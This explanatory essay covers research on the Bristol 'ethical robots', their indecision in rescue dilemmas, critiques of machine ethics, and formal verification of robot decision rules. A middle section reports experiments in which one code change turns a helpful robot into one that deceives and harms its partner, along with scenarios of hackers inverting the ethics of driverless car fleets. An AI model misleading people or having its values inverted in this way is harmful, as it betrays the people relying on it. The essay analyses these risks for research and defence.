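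5. Each turn uses up time, while both proxy humans keep moving towards the hole. Because the robot stays near the middle, both rescues become impossible at about the same moment.

The score for blocking a person does not increase because the robot has already started toward them. Blocking the first person scores 14 whether the robot is 40 cm or 5 cm away, as long as the simulated robot arrives in time.

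The simulation is also wrong about what the robot itself will do. In each simulated run, the robot carries out a single action for the full 10 seconds. The real robot may drop that action after half a second, when the engine runs again. The simulation cannot predict this because it contains no copy of the engine, so the scores never account for the disadvantage of repeatedly changing course.

In one run in the 2014 paper, the robot had detected both dangers 5.7 seconds after the start. At 7.6 seconds it had still not chosen between the two proxy humans, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to save either. It had time for nine or ten new decisions in the 4.8 seconds between detecting the dangers and missing that chance. After missing it, the robot turned back to its own goal, which it reached at 21.2 seconds.

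Winfield told the engineering magazine Create Digital that the team took a while to find this explanation. He described the robot as "changing its mind" but added that it does not have a mind.

Winfield and colleagues attribute the 19 successful runs to noise, since a perfectly symmetrical dilemma gives the robot no reason to favour either side. The robots never started from exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes predicted one fall a cycle before the other. For that half second only one proxy human was in danger, which gave the robot a head start on one rescue. After that rescue, the situation was the same as in the second trial, and in three runs there was enough time left for the other rescue.

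A slow engine helps when two people are in danger. If it ran twenty times a second instead of twice, a head start of one cycle would last only a twentieth of a second, and the robot would have far more opportunities to turn back. So although frequent updates correct errors when the robot is rescuing one person, they can make a rescue of two people worse.

The 58% thus largely reflects how uneven the starts were. If the team had placed and started the robots more precisely, the same program would probably have saved fewer.

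### What a commitment rule would change

In a talk titled *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (2015), Winfield, Blum and Liu attributed the robot's indecision to its lack of lasting memory. It has a working memory in which it "imagines" its next actions, but it doesn't remember what it has done. They rejected the obvious remedy, making the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, as "just as bad", a move "from indecision to uni-decision".

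In the balanced dilemma, a robot that sticks to its first choice does better than one that dithers, because it saves one person where the dithering robot may save nobody. But the worry about a robot that cannot reconsider makes sense in other situations. If the first person sees the hole and stops, for example, the robot would keep driving towards someone who is already safe while the second person falls.

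A margin is a compromise between these two extremes. But the 2017 ethical layer requires the best option to lead the next best by 0.2, which is a problem when two rescues score alike, because neither meets the requirement.

Suppose the two rescues are scored separately at 0.62 each, while walking on scores 0.08. The rescues are the best and next-best options, so the lead is zero, short of the margin the layer needs to intervene. If the robot is still on its own errand, it walks on and both people come to harm. If it has already set off towards one of them, the same margin keeps it from dithering between the two.

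The NAO in the dilemma trials instead intervened and then switched rescues. This fits the 2016 version of the rule better, because it compares the best option with the worst. The gap here is 0.54, so the layer intervenes and sends the robot to whichever rescue is ahead, even if the lead is only 0.01. A second later the other rescue may be ahead. The dates also fit, since Winfield was showing film of the indecisive NAO by March 2016 and the journal did not receive the later version until that November.

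It is also possible that one rescue did gain a lead of 0.2 during the trial. The safety score is steep near its midpoint, where moving a predicted stopping place by about 8 cm changes the score by 0.2.

A better margin would compare each new option with the robot's current one. The table below shows how four rules handle the same events.

| Rule | Two equal rescues appear while the robot is on its own errand | The rescue it did not choose moves slightly ahead | The first person stops unaided |
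|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best option afresh each cycle | Goes to one person | Turns to the other | Turns to the other |
| Intervene only if the best option leads the next best by 0.2 | Walks on | Walks on | Goes to the other |
| Keep the first choice whatever happens | Goes to one person | Continues | Continues, and the other comes to harm |
| Change only for an option 0.2 better than the current one | Goes to one person | Continues | Turns to the other |

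The last rule requires the robot to remember only its current destination, but the robot will sometimes finish a rescue that has become slightly the worse of the two. Someone also has to choose a margin large enough that noise can't turn the robot round, but small enough that the robot can still change its destination when the other rescue becomes clearly better.

Asimov wrote about the same problem in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*. In a passage that a reader of Winfield's blog quoted, a modern robot that finds two harms exactly equal picks one at random and sticks to it without hesitating.

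### Leaving the choice to noise

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule. They argue in the 2014 paper that such a rule "should be determined on ethical rather than engineering grounds", and that roboticists and ethicists would have to design and validate such robots together. Winfield adds on his blog that they also wanted to see how the robot would handle a balanced dilemma.

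The first reason is a good one for not programming the robot to prefer, say, children to adults. It is a weaker reason for leaving out commitment, because deciding whom to save is separate from deciding whether to finish a rescue once it has begun. It is hard to think of a moral view that would favour letting both people fall when the robot could save either. The robot could choose one at random and commit to that choice without preferring either person.

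Without the rule, the robot in the e-puck trials tended to save whichever proxy human triggered a prediction first, which depended on small accidents of timing and position. The NAO version had an actual, though unintended, preference. Winfield says in a footnote that it would favour the slower of two proxy humans, as a side effect of how it selects actions. He doesn't explain why, but a likely cause is that the layer drops any interception point the robot cannot reach before the proxy human, so a slower one leaves it with more usable options.

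One could defend a preference for slower people, who might be elderly or injured, or object that the robot has more time to reach a slow walker and should go to the fast one first. An ethicist who reviewed only the stated rules would not find the preference for slower people.

### How far a robot can stand in for a person

The trials show that a physical robot can simulate, score and act quickly enough to interrupt another moving robot, despite slipping wheels and paths that are never quite straight. A purely simulated trial could not show this. But the proxy humans were much easier to predict and stop than people are.

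The team programmed the proxy humans to move exactly as the straight-line model predicts. This made the model correct apart from small errors of movement, so the trials cannot show how well the robot copes when the model is wrong. A real person who sees a robot approaching might speed up or walk round it. Because a NAO is less than 60 cm tall, the person might also step over it or trip over it.

Speed matters as much. The NAO standing in for a person moved at 0.03 m/s, but people commonly walk at around 1.3 m/s, more than 40 times as fast. A woman walking at that speed would reach a hole 13 m away in 10 seconds. The ethical NAO could move 80 cm in that time, so it could save her only if it were already standing almost in her path.

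The robot also had information that a robot in a street would lack. External cameras gave it everyone's position, and its map of the dangerous place was complete and correct. Winfield told the electronics magazine Elektor that the robot should be able to cope with unknown situations if it can sense the world well enough, because each simulation starts from the current state of the world. The e-puck trials did not test this, because the map and the list of actions were fixed. He also told the magazine that accurate sensing was still a hard problem and that a practical ethical robot was a long way off. In his 2025 talk he said that no ethical robots were yet in use in the real world and that he expected none for some years.

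### Ethics, or safety for two

In 2014, Winfield and colleagues claimed only to have found a possible route to engineering a "minimally ethical" robot. They did not suggest that a robot which seems to implement part of Asimov's laws is "ethical in any formal sense" that an ethicist might accept.

Winfield wrote in 2025 that the 2014 trial was, to the best of his knowledge, the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. But he and Vanderelst had written in 2017 that Anderson and Anderson had also put ethical principles into a physical robot, in work published in 2010. That robot, another NAO, decided whether to remind a patient to take medicine and whether to report a refusal. Whether the 2014 trial came first depends on what counts as explicitly ethical.

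The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey doubts that the e-pucks qualify as ethical. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), she objects that researchers use words such as "ethical" without enough justification for behaviour that often has more to do with safety than with morality. The e-puck's programmers set its preferences in advance, and even its hesitation between two proxy humans results from their code. The robot handles one kind of situation and cannot justify what it does. She suggests that it may be better described, on Moor's scale, as an implicit ethical agent, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. She still credits the team with building and testing something in a field with a great deal of abstract discussion.

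Winfield accepts that the robots cannot choose how to behave, but argues that "being programmed to behave ethically does not mean you are not ethical". Sharkey cites the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who regards autonomy as a key part of moral agency and contrasts a soldier who can refuse an immoral command with a machine that cannot. She says a similar objection applies to Winfield's robots. The two sides largely agree about what the robots do, but disagree about whether an agent must be able to act otherwise to be called ethical.

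The technical form of the objection is that this is collision avoidance applied to someone else. That is a mostly accurate description of the mechanism, since the engine predicts the proxy human's fall with the same simulation and the same virtual hole that it uses to predict the robot's own. Winfield himself described the robots to Create Digital as "kind of 'safety plus'".

The "plus" still changes the robot's behaviour. Ordinary collision avoidance prevents harm that the robot would otherwise cause or suffer. The ethical robot leaves its task to prevent harm that doesn't involve it, as Asimov's clause about inaction requires. A barrier that closes when someone gets too near the edge of a railway platform also prevents such harm, though few people would call it ethical. The robot does more than the barrier in one respect, because it compares several courses of action and ranks another's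 safety above its own. But the programmers chose that ranking, and when it produced a tie, the robot had no other basis for deciding.

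## Reversing the robot's aim with a small change of code

Programmers choose how the robot ranks outcomes, so they can choose a ranking that harms people. Vanderelst and Winfield tried this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a 2016 preprint that became a conference paper in 2018. By changing one line of code, they turned a robot that helped its partner win a game into one that took the winning place for itself, and then into one that made its partner lose.

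### A shell game for two robots

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on which one. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player whose robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision. Walter points out the right cup and stops her if she is about to pick a wrong one.

The laboratory version used two NAO robots and two marked positions on the floor, which served as buttons. A robot pressed a button by walking onto it. Pressing one button won, and pressing the other lost. The assistant knew the winning button from the start of each trial, but the proxy human did not, and set off towards whichever button the experimenters had selected.

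The assistant ran a version of the ethical layer and considered five actions:

- do nothing
- walk to the left button
- walk to the right button
- stay put and point to the left button
- stay put and point to the right button

The robot predicted outcomes much as in the Asimov trials, but inferred the proxy human's destination from its direction of travel instead of its gaze. For the two pointing actions, the robot assumed that the proxy human would believe the advice, abandon its own choice and go where the robot pointed. The experimenters had programmed the proxy human to do this, so the assumption was always correct.

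The layer scored each robot's final position with the same S-shaped curve as before, but now used the distance from the losing button. A robot standing on that button scored 0.08, and one standing well away from it scored almost 1.

### Three ways to use the same scores

Vanderelst and Winfield then compared three rules for turning the two scores into a total:

ethical robot: total = person's score

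competitive robot: total = robot's own score

aggressive robot: total = −(person's score)

In each case, the layer carries out the action with the highest total if that total exceeds the lowest by more than 0.2. The ethical rule is simpler than the one in the Asimov trials because it leaves out orders and the robot's own safety.

The table below gives the person's score for three of the five actions. (The scores for walking depend on where the two paths would meet.)

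| Robot's action | Person heading for the winning button | Person heading for the losing button |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Almost 1 | 0.08 |
| Point to the winning button | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Point to the losing button | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The ethical robot picks the action with the highest number in a column, while the aggressive robot picks the one with the lowest, because the minus sign turns the lowest score into the highest total. When the person is already heading where the robot would send them, several actions tie, including doing nothing. The published rule does not specify how to break the tie, but in the trials the robot did nothing.

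| Robot | Person starts towards the winning button | Person starts towards the losing button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Does nothing, and the person wins | Points to the winning button, and the person switches and wins |
| Competitive | Goes to the winning button and blocks the person | Goes to the winning button, and the person loses |
| Aggressive | Points to the losing button, and the person switches and loses | Does nothing, and the person loses |

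Vanderelst and Winfield plot three replications of each of these six cases, or 18 runs in all. Three runs per case are too few to show how often a robot would fail, but they are enough to show that the edit changes what the robot does, which is the only claim here. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising."

The experiment shows that a robot can use the same predictions to help, compete with or harm a person. To mislead someone, the aggressive robot must predict where they are going, which button will make them lose the game and how they will respond to advice. The ethical robot needs the same information to help them, so predicting that a person will lose does not in itself give a robot a reason to prevent it. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the problem to grow, because a robot that understood people's weaknesses, preferences and emotions well enough to protect them could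 also hurt them more effectively.

The competitive robot is weaker evidence, because it hardly needs to predict the person. It has information on which button wins and walks to that button. Its formula includes only the robot's distance from the losing button, not whether the robot wins. If the robot starts a metre from the losing button, standing still scores 0.999. It presumably walked to the winning button because that was slightly further from the losing one, and because the layer compares the best action with the worst. Under the 2017 version of the layer, which requires a lead of 0.2 over the next-best action, the robot would have stayed where it was.

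The aggressive robot also faced an unusually trusting player. A real player who lost twice would probably stop taking its advice, and with only two buttons, she could then win every time by choosing the one it didn't recommend. To keep cheating her, the robot would have to model her distrust or give good advice some of the time.

### How far the result extends

The experiment does not show that harmful robots would be hard to build without research on ethical ones. A swindler who wanted a robot to point to the wrong cup could program it to do that without an ethical layer or a simulation. The layer would save him work only where situations vary too much to list in advance, because the simulation would then find the harmful action for him.

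It also does not show that every design can be reversed as easily. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which Winfield co-wrote, notes that a system's ethical and unethical behaviours are "not necessarily symmetrical". For example, if the e-puck's rule were reversed while a woman was walking towards the hole, the robot would let her fall, but so would most robots with no ethical rule. The reversal would only remove her protection. If she were walking safely past the hole, and the worst action on the list were a collision, the reversed robot would run into her. The list of actions therefore limits the harm a reversed robot can do. The shell-game robot could make a winning player lose because its list included pointing and the player believed the robot.

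The ethical layer reduces the robot's ethics to one number, so adding a minus sign is enough to reverse the robot's aim. Because the layer is separate from the rest of the program, an attacker also knows where to look. If a designer spread the ethics throughout the controller, an attacker might find no single line to change, but the ethics would also be harder to inspect. Vanderelst and Winfield did not test such a design.

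An attacker might not need to change the code. The ethical robot relies on someone to tell it which button wins. If that person swapped the labels, the robot would send people to the losing button even though its scoring rule was unchanged. Learning systems can also be manipulated by the people who use them. Charisi and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew after 16 hours because users had trained it to make offensive statements by talking to it.

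### Manufacturers, users and hackers

The 2018 paper describes three ways a real robot's ethics could go wrong. One is that a manufacturer might build in subtle unethical behaviour for profit, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions software. Vanderelst and Winfield see no technical remedy for this, although fear of exposure and compliance with standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, might discourage it.

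A user or support engineer might also choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. The paper proposes having no adjustable ethics settings. But Charisi and colleagues suggested in 2017 that users of care robots might choose some settings themselves, such as how much privacy they want. They also proposed storing a robot's ethical rules in a standard, readable script so that regulators could check them. A readable script would also help an attacker, and they accept that it would need protection from hackers.

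Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious danger. They imagine someone altering the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turning the cars into weapons. Cars without explicit ethics can also be hacked, but the paper argues that they are much harder to weaponise, and that concentrating a robot's behaviour in a few rules makes the robot "uniquely vulnerable".

The experiments don't test that comparison. The researchers had full access to their own code, and someone with the same access to an ordinary car could disable its brakes. Their argument is more convincing for an attacker who wants to cause harm in many situations, because a car with a reversed ethical rule would look for the most harmful action it could take wherever it was, rather than just failing to stop.

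One possible defence is to make the robot check its ethical rules with a secure server. The two versions of the paper differ on what should happen when the check fails:

- In 2016, the robot shuts down. This prevents it from acting on altered rules, but an attacker who blocked the server could immobilise every robot that relied on it, perhaps just when somebody needed help.
- In 2018, only the ethics shut down and the robot carries on without them. An attacker who blocked the server would then remove the robot's ability to rescue people, but would not gain a weapon.

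Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that encryption or a server check would stop a determined attacker, who could steal the keys. A server check also would not protect against a dishonest manufacturer, since the manufacturer would presumably supply the rules that the server approves.

They therefore conclude that engineering cannot guarantee the security of ethical robots and that regulation and legislation are also needed. In their view, robots are tools, and people are always responsible for how robots behave. They noted that the guidelines drafted by then had not produced binding codes for robotics, although product liability law and the laws of war already covered some uses.

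The 2016 preprint still advocated ethical robots but warned that, without legislation, they would increase the risk of misuse. The 2018 paper said that even with strong governance, the risks raise "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. The experiments are the same in both versions, so the harsher conclusion rests on the argument about hacking. The title of Winfield's 2025 talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, suggests that he still holds this view.

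### Whether to build moral machines at all

The shell-game experiments led Vanderelst and Winfield to question the argument that engineers should build robots that prevent harm if they can. Others had already rejected it on different grounds. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that the way to stop machines from hurting people is to make them safe. A lift door has a sensor and a lawnmower has a guard, and neither needs to reason about morality. If a machine is too complex to predict, they would restrict where people can use it. They also object to the word "moral" because it encourages users to believe that a robot cares about them. They want a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills until someone offers better reasons for building them, though academic research could continue.

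Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins apply the term "artificial moral agent" only to robots whose moral reasoning goes beyond safety. In a joint reply (Fossa, Neely and colleagues, 2019), Winfield and other researchers also apply the term to implicit ethical agents, such as a robot that stops when someone steps in front of it.

The fullest reply comes from Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but give three kinds of case in which safety is not enough:

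- Someone needs rescuing. A safe robot won't push a man into a river, but it won't pull him out either.
- The safety of one person conflicts with that of another, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine and the robot must weigh her health against her right to decide.

The rescue case describes what the Bristol robots do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that rescue is just another safety feature and need not be called moral, but renaming it would not make the robot harder to reverse. A machine that predicts falls and steps in to prevent them could be turned against people whether its maker sold it as "ethical" or as "safe". A moratorium on robots said to reason ethically would not cover those sold as "safe".

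Miller and colleagues object to Winfield's trials on the grounds that a more capable robot would have saved more lives than a more ethical one. Formosa and Ryan reply that robots need both capability and ethics, because even a very capable robot will sometimes be unable to save everyone and will have to choose whom to save. That is true in general, but it does not explain the e-puck's failures, which came from dithering.

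Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, take a position between the two sides. They note that "ethical machine" can mean one that behaves acceptably or one that can reason about ethical problems. The reasoning is worth having only if it improves the behaviour. They think it could do so where duties conflict and designers can neither write a precise rule nor list every situation in advance. They contrast this with a machine that estimates a patient's blood sugar from video and offers insulin above a fixed level, which solves a hard factual problem but a trivial ethical one. The shell-game robot is similar, since nearly all its work goes into predicting where people will end up.

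Cave and colleagues cite the reversal experiments and treat corruption as a serious risk to weigh against the benefits of ethical machines. They add that ordinary machines can be corrupted too, so refusing to build ethical ones would not solve the problem, and that ethical reasoning might make some systems harder to corrupt. They would build ethical machines only if researchers can manage the risks or regulators confine the machines to low-risk uses.

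Formosa and Ryan do not discuss reversal or hacking. Under their general approach of judging each use separately, hacking could count as a reason to keep moral machines out of some jobs. But the jobs where ethical reasoning would help most are often those where reversing it would do the most damage. Formosa and Ryan's main example is the driverless car, which may have to choose between two victims in a fraction of a second, with no time to consult a person. Vanderelst and Winfield consider the same car the clearest case of a machine that should not have explicit ethics. Neither paper estimates how often cars face such choices, how much better an ethical rule would handle them than simply braking, or how likely an attack on a whole fleet is, all of which one would need to know to settle the matter.

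## What formal verification has proved

The Bristol group's laboratory trials covered a few arrangements of robots and hazards, each repeated a few times. A robot at work would meet arrangements that nobody had tried. Even if the group started the proxy human from thousands of positions, it could still miss the one from which a rescue fails. Winfield and his colleagues therefore also worked with specialists in formal verification, who use logic to prove that a program has a stated property.

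The main method is model checking, an automatic search of every possible run of a program or model to see whether a stated property always holds. An ordinary test runs the program once, with one set of inputs. A model checker runs it until more than one thing could happen next, such as a person stepping forward or standing still, then follows one branch to the end before going back to follow the other. If the property fails in any run, the checker reports the sequence of events that led to the failure. If the search finishes without finding a failure, the property holds in every possible run, however rare.

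The search can finish only if the number of situations is finite. A person can stand in infinitely many positions on a real floor, so engineers have to replace the floor with a simplified version that has finitely many positions, and the proof then applies to that version.

### Filtering actions by priority

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to the consequence engine. They had to rewrite the engine because the e-puck's program was in Python and their checker, Agent Java Pathfinder, works on Java programs. The new version is declarative, meaning its code specifies what makes one action preferable to another and leaves the step-by-step procedure to general software. They built the whole prototype in less than a week.

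Like the original, the rewritten engine simulates every available action. It labels each one with the predicted outcomes, such as "human, hole" or "robot, collision". It then filters the actions using a table of how bad each outcome is and a priority order that puts humans before the robot. It keeps the actions with the lowest total harm to humans and, from those, the ones with the least harm to the robot. Ordinary action selection then picks whichever remaining action takes the robot closest to its goal.

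Filtering for the robot as well fixes the problem of ties in the original rule, which could send the robot into the hole while a person walked safely past. In the table below, the robot would bump into the person only by going ahead right:

| Robot's action | Danger to person | Danger to robot | After filtering for the person | After filtering for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 0 | Kept | Kept |
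| Ahead | 0 | 10 | Kept | Removed |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Removed | |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | Kept | Kept |

When the person is about to fall, the first filter leaves only "ahead right", so the robot still performs the rescue.

Human safety still takes strict priority. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield point out that their language cannot express an exception, such as letting the robot come "too close" to a human if that would save the robot from destruction. The language also evaluates only one action at a time, so the robot could take a harmless action that leaves it in a position where every further action harms someone.

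### Two people on a grid of 25 squares

The researchers needed a finite world to check the engine together with its surroundings, so they used a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that no human ever falls, because some humans do fall on this grid. In several situations the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot, which moves in straight lines, would fall in before reaching the human.

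Dennis, Fisher and Winfield then tested a narrower claim. They added signals to the simulated world that showed when a human was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to them. The signals did not affect the robot's behaviour, but the checker could use them. It proved, for each of the two humans, that if the robot believes the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, the human never falls.

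This result is better than one would expect, because if both humans were in danger and within reach, the robot would have to leave one of them at risk. That never happened on the grid. The robot could not detect any danger until a human had taken at least one step, and its own first move always took it to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. From there, whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked its way to the second. The proof is valid, but it does not show that the engine can handle a choice between two people.

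The researchers also exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, the first human never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875. At least one human is therefore always safe on the grid, whereas at least one was safe in 58% of the e-puck runs. This difference does not show that the rewritten engine is better, because the grid robot can cross the whole floor in one step and so loses no time when it switches from one person to the other, as the real robot did when it dithered. The simulated humans also pause at random, while the e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole.

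### Checking the engine without a world

Since the grid affected the results so much, the researchers also verified the engine alone. They gave it four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for one action and 65,536 for all four, and the checker covered every one. It proved, among other things, that:

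- if the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action
- if it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, every other action would put the human or the robot in the hole, or involve the human in a collision.

These results assume nothing about the surroundings, so they are more general than the grid results. But they cover only the choice between predicted outcomes, and they apply to the rewritten engine, not to the code that ran on the e-puck, which used weighted potential functions. Bremner and colleagues, who include all three researchers, later concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model of ethical code when it is mixed in with the rest of a Python program.

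### A robot designed for verification

Bremner and colleagues designed the decision-making of their 2019 NAO robot so that a formal verification tool could check it. They kept the simulator and the idea of a separate ethical layer but added a planner, a set of logical rules and a recorder.

The planner proposes rescues only if every task suggested by the robot's ordinary controller would leave the person too close to danger. It offers three places to intercept the person: the earliest point on their predicted path that the robot can reach in time, and two evenly spaced points further along. The e-puck instead had to simulate a whole grid of destinations, which would be impractical in most settings. The researchers accept that their way of choosing interception points suits this experiment and would not generalise well.

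The rules follow a style of programming called beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the information a program has, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Each rule has a condition and a consequence, for example "if danger is close and this task is the best available, make it the current task". The ethical layer uses beliefs and rules but no goals of its own, because its job is only to choose between tasks. It compares them in pairs, in this order:

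1. Prefer the task that leaves the person further from danger.
2. If they are equal on that, prefer the one that takes the robot closer to where a person has ordered it to go.
3. If they are still equal, prefer the one that keeps the robot further from danger.
4. If they are still equal, prefer less walking when the person is close to danger, and a longer wait at the interception point when they are not.

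The first three comparisons use thresholds. With a danger threshold of 1.5 m, tasks that leave the person 1.6 m and 3 m from the hazard count as equally good, so the robot does not endanger itself for a trivial gain. Within 1.5 m of the hazard, the person's safety outweighs any danger to the robot, as in the 2016 version. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are part of the robot's ethics, and they prefer clearly labelled numbers to a single combined score.

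### The ethical black box

The recorder, or "ethical black box", is modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed such a device for robots in 2017. In the NAO it stores, with the time of each entry:

- the positions of the robots and objects
- the tasks the robot considered and the measurements for each
- the robot's beliefs, the rules that fired and the results of the comparisons.

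An investigator could use the log to reconstruct why the robot stepped in front of someone. A log of a neural network's calculations would be much less useful, because a list of numbers is not an explanation. Bremner and colleagues want outsiders to have access to logs like the robot's, and note that makers of partly autonomous cars had so far let only their own experts see the equivalent data.

### Five demonstrations

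The researchers reconstructed the four earlier NAO tests of Asimov's laws in the same arena and added a fifth. The proxy human walked at about 0.02 m/s and the ethical robot at about 0.04 m/s. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe.

| Demonstration | Proxy human's goal | Robot's goal at the start | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | None | A | Went to B |
| Obedience | None | A, by order | Went to A |
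| Rescue | A | B | Stopped the proxy human, then went to B |
| Rescue against an order | A | A, by order | Stopped the proxy human, then went to A |
| Rescue with the extra rules on walking and waiting | A | B | Stopped the proxy human nearer to A, then went to B |

The two rescues without the extra rules are better evidence about obedience than the earlier NAO trials, because in these rescues the order changes where the robot ends up. The evidence on reliability is weaker because Bremner and colleagues report only one trial of each kind. They describe these trials as representative of several but do not say how many they ran.

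The log of the plain rescue shows how the rules work. The robot had five options: the two objects and three interception points. Going to either object or the furthest interception point would have left the proxy human too close to danger. The other two points would have saved the proxy human but put the robot within its own danger threshold, so it chose the one further from the hazard. The simulated travel times were slightly wrong, and the robot arrived from the side instead of standing in the path. It still stopped the proxy human because it replanned about once a second.

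With the extra rules, the robot chose a point that was closer to the hazard but gave it longer to wait, and it met the proxy human directly on its path. The researchers also reduced the danger zone from 1 m to 0.5 m for this trial so that the rules would work in a small arena. The rules therefore may not account for the whole difference.

### Three laws, two or three tasks

The researchers translated the Python rules automatically into a model that Agent Java Pathfinder could search. They then checked three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws, for the case in which a person has given the robot an order:

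- If the robot chooses a task, either that task does not put the person in significant danger, or the alternative would put them in greater danger.
- If the chosen task takes the robot further from where the person ordered it to go, the alternative would put the person in more danger.
- If the chosen task puts the robot in more danger, the alternative would either put the person in more danger or leave the robot much further from where the person ordered it to go.

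When the robot had two tasks to choose from, the checker proved each property in under a minute, searching 1,192 states, but with three tasks it was still running after a week and the researchers stopped it. The search grows quickly because the checker tries every possible answer to every comparison. Each pair of tasks needs three comparisons with three possible answers each (one task is better, the other is better, or they are equal), which gives 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27 × 27 × 27, or 19,683 combinations, not counting walking and waiting.

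Many of these combinations are impossible. The checker included cases where the first task is safer than the second, the second safer than the third, and the third safer than the first. No task is best in such a circle, so the robot chooses none, and an attempt to prove that it always chooses one failed quickly. After the researchers added the assumption that circles never occur, the checker proved that the robot always chooses a task, and it proved the three properties in 64 to 76 hours each, searching about 1.7 million states. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that the assumption is sound, because real distances and times cannot form circles.

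The supplement also assumes that no two tasks have the same distance or time. If two tied on everything, neither would be best and the rule would select nothing. Exact ties are rare with real measurements, but a balanced dilemma comes close to one. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) also ranks actions by a strict order of priorities, using a small program meant as a step towards training AI systems on checkable rules. When two actions tie, the program reports that its rules do not settle the choice, so that a person can make it.

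The proof also covers only three tasks, while the robot chose among five in the rescues. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three. The properties probably hold for five as well, since the chosen task has to beat each of the others in turn. But the model checker did not confirm this, and without further assumptions five tasks would give about 200 trillion combinations. The researchers believe theirs is the first formally verified ethical robot, though a footnote limits the claim to a simple laboratory scenario.

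### A wrong prediction and a correct proof

Bremner and colleagues say of the robot that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons", meaning that, given its beliefs, it always chooses the option its ethical rules rank highest. They do not claim to have proved that it always does the right thing, which they say nobody can show in an unpredictable world.

This leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose there is a hole at A and a table at B, 3 m apart, and a woman is walking towards the table. The robot extends her direction of travel in a straight line, finds that B is the nearest object to it, and predicts that she will end up 3 m from the hole. Since that is beyond the 1.5 m threshold, the planner proposes no rescue and the robot continues with its own task. When she is 2.6 m from the hole, she turns and walks towards it, reaching it in two seconds at an ordinary walking speed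 of 1.3 m/s. In that time the robot can make only about two new decisions and move 8 cm, so she falls in.

All three properties held throughout. Before the person turned, none of the robot's tasks seemed to put her in danger. After she turned, no task could save her, so none was better than the one the robot chose. The robot's decision was correct each time, but its prediction was wrong. The opposite mistake, predicting danger where there is none, would also satisfy the properties, and the robot would block someone who was about to stop anyway.

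The proof doesn't even cover the code that compares the predictions. The checker never runs that code, but supplies every answer it could give. A slip in the paper shows why this matters. As printed, the formal definition of "better for the person" favours the task that leaves them nearer to danger. The surrounding text has it the right way round and the robot behaved correctly, so the error is presumably only on the page. If it had been in the code, the robot would have steered people towards hazards and all three proofs would still have succeeded. (Two of the three printed formulas also fail to match their descriptions. Bremner and colleagues have archived the verification files, so readers can check what they ran.)

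A robot that dithered, turning from one person to another every second, would also satisfy all three properties as long as each choice ranked highest at the time, because each property concerns a single choice. To rule this out, the researchers would need a property about sequences of choices, for instance that a robot with time to complete a rescue eventually completes one.

There is a good case for proving that the robot ranks its predictions correctly. Engineers can then rule out the ranking when something goes wrong, and they can test the simulator and the sensors in other ways. But the proof doesn't require the robot to look carefully before it predicts. People judge one another partly by what they knew at the time, yet they still blame a driver for failing to look, just as they blame one for not caring. It is therefore generous to say that the robot acts for "the right reasons" when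 the predictions it ranks may be careless. The ranking is also the simplest part of the system, and it did not cause the failures in the Bristol trials.

The limit also applies to AI systems that don't move. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an AI assistant with a rule against manipulating its user. If the assistant's model of the situation wrongly classes emotional pressure as harmless, the assistant can apply the rule correctly and still manipulate someone. They compare this to checking a computer chip, where a proof covers the design but not mistakes in how engineers modelled it.

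### Beyond the single decision

Including uncertainty in the decision is one way to reduce the gap. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues note in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) that most machine ethics programs either assume that each action has one certain outcome, as the Bristol robots do, or choose the action with the best average outcome. Averages can give results few people would accept. For example, if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death.

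Kolker and colleagues base their alternative on the work of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The program treats each possible outcome as if it had already happened, and checks whether another action would have avoided the harm and was, beforehand, less likely to cause it. It then picks the action least likely to be open to that objection. The program also plans several steps ahead, which the 2015 engine could not do. Kolker and colleagues tested it on a thought experiment about a diabetic man who could steal his neighbour's insulin, not on a robot. A rescue robot using this method would need realistic probabilities, such as the chance that a woman walking past a hole will turn towards it.

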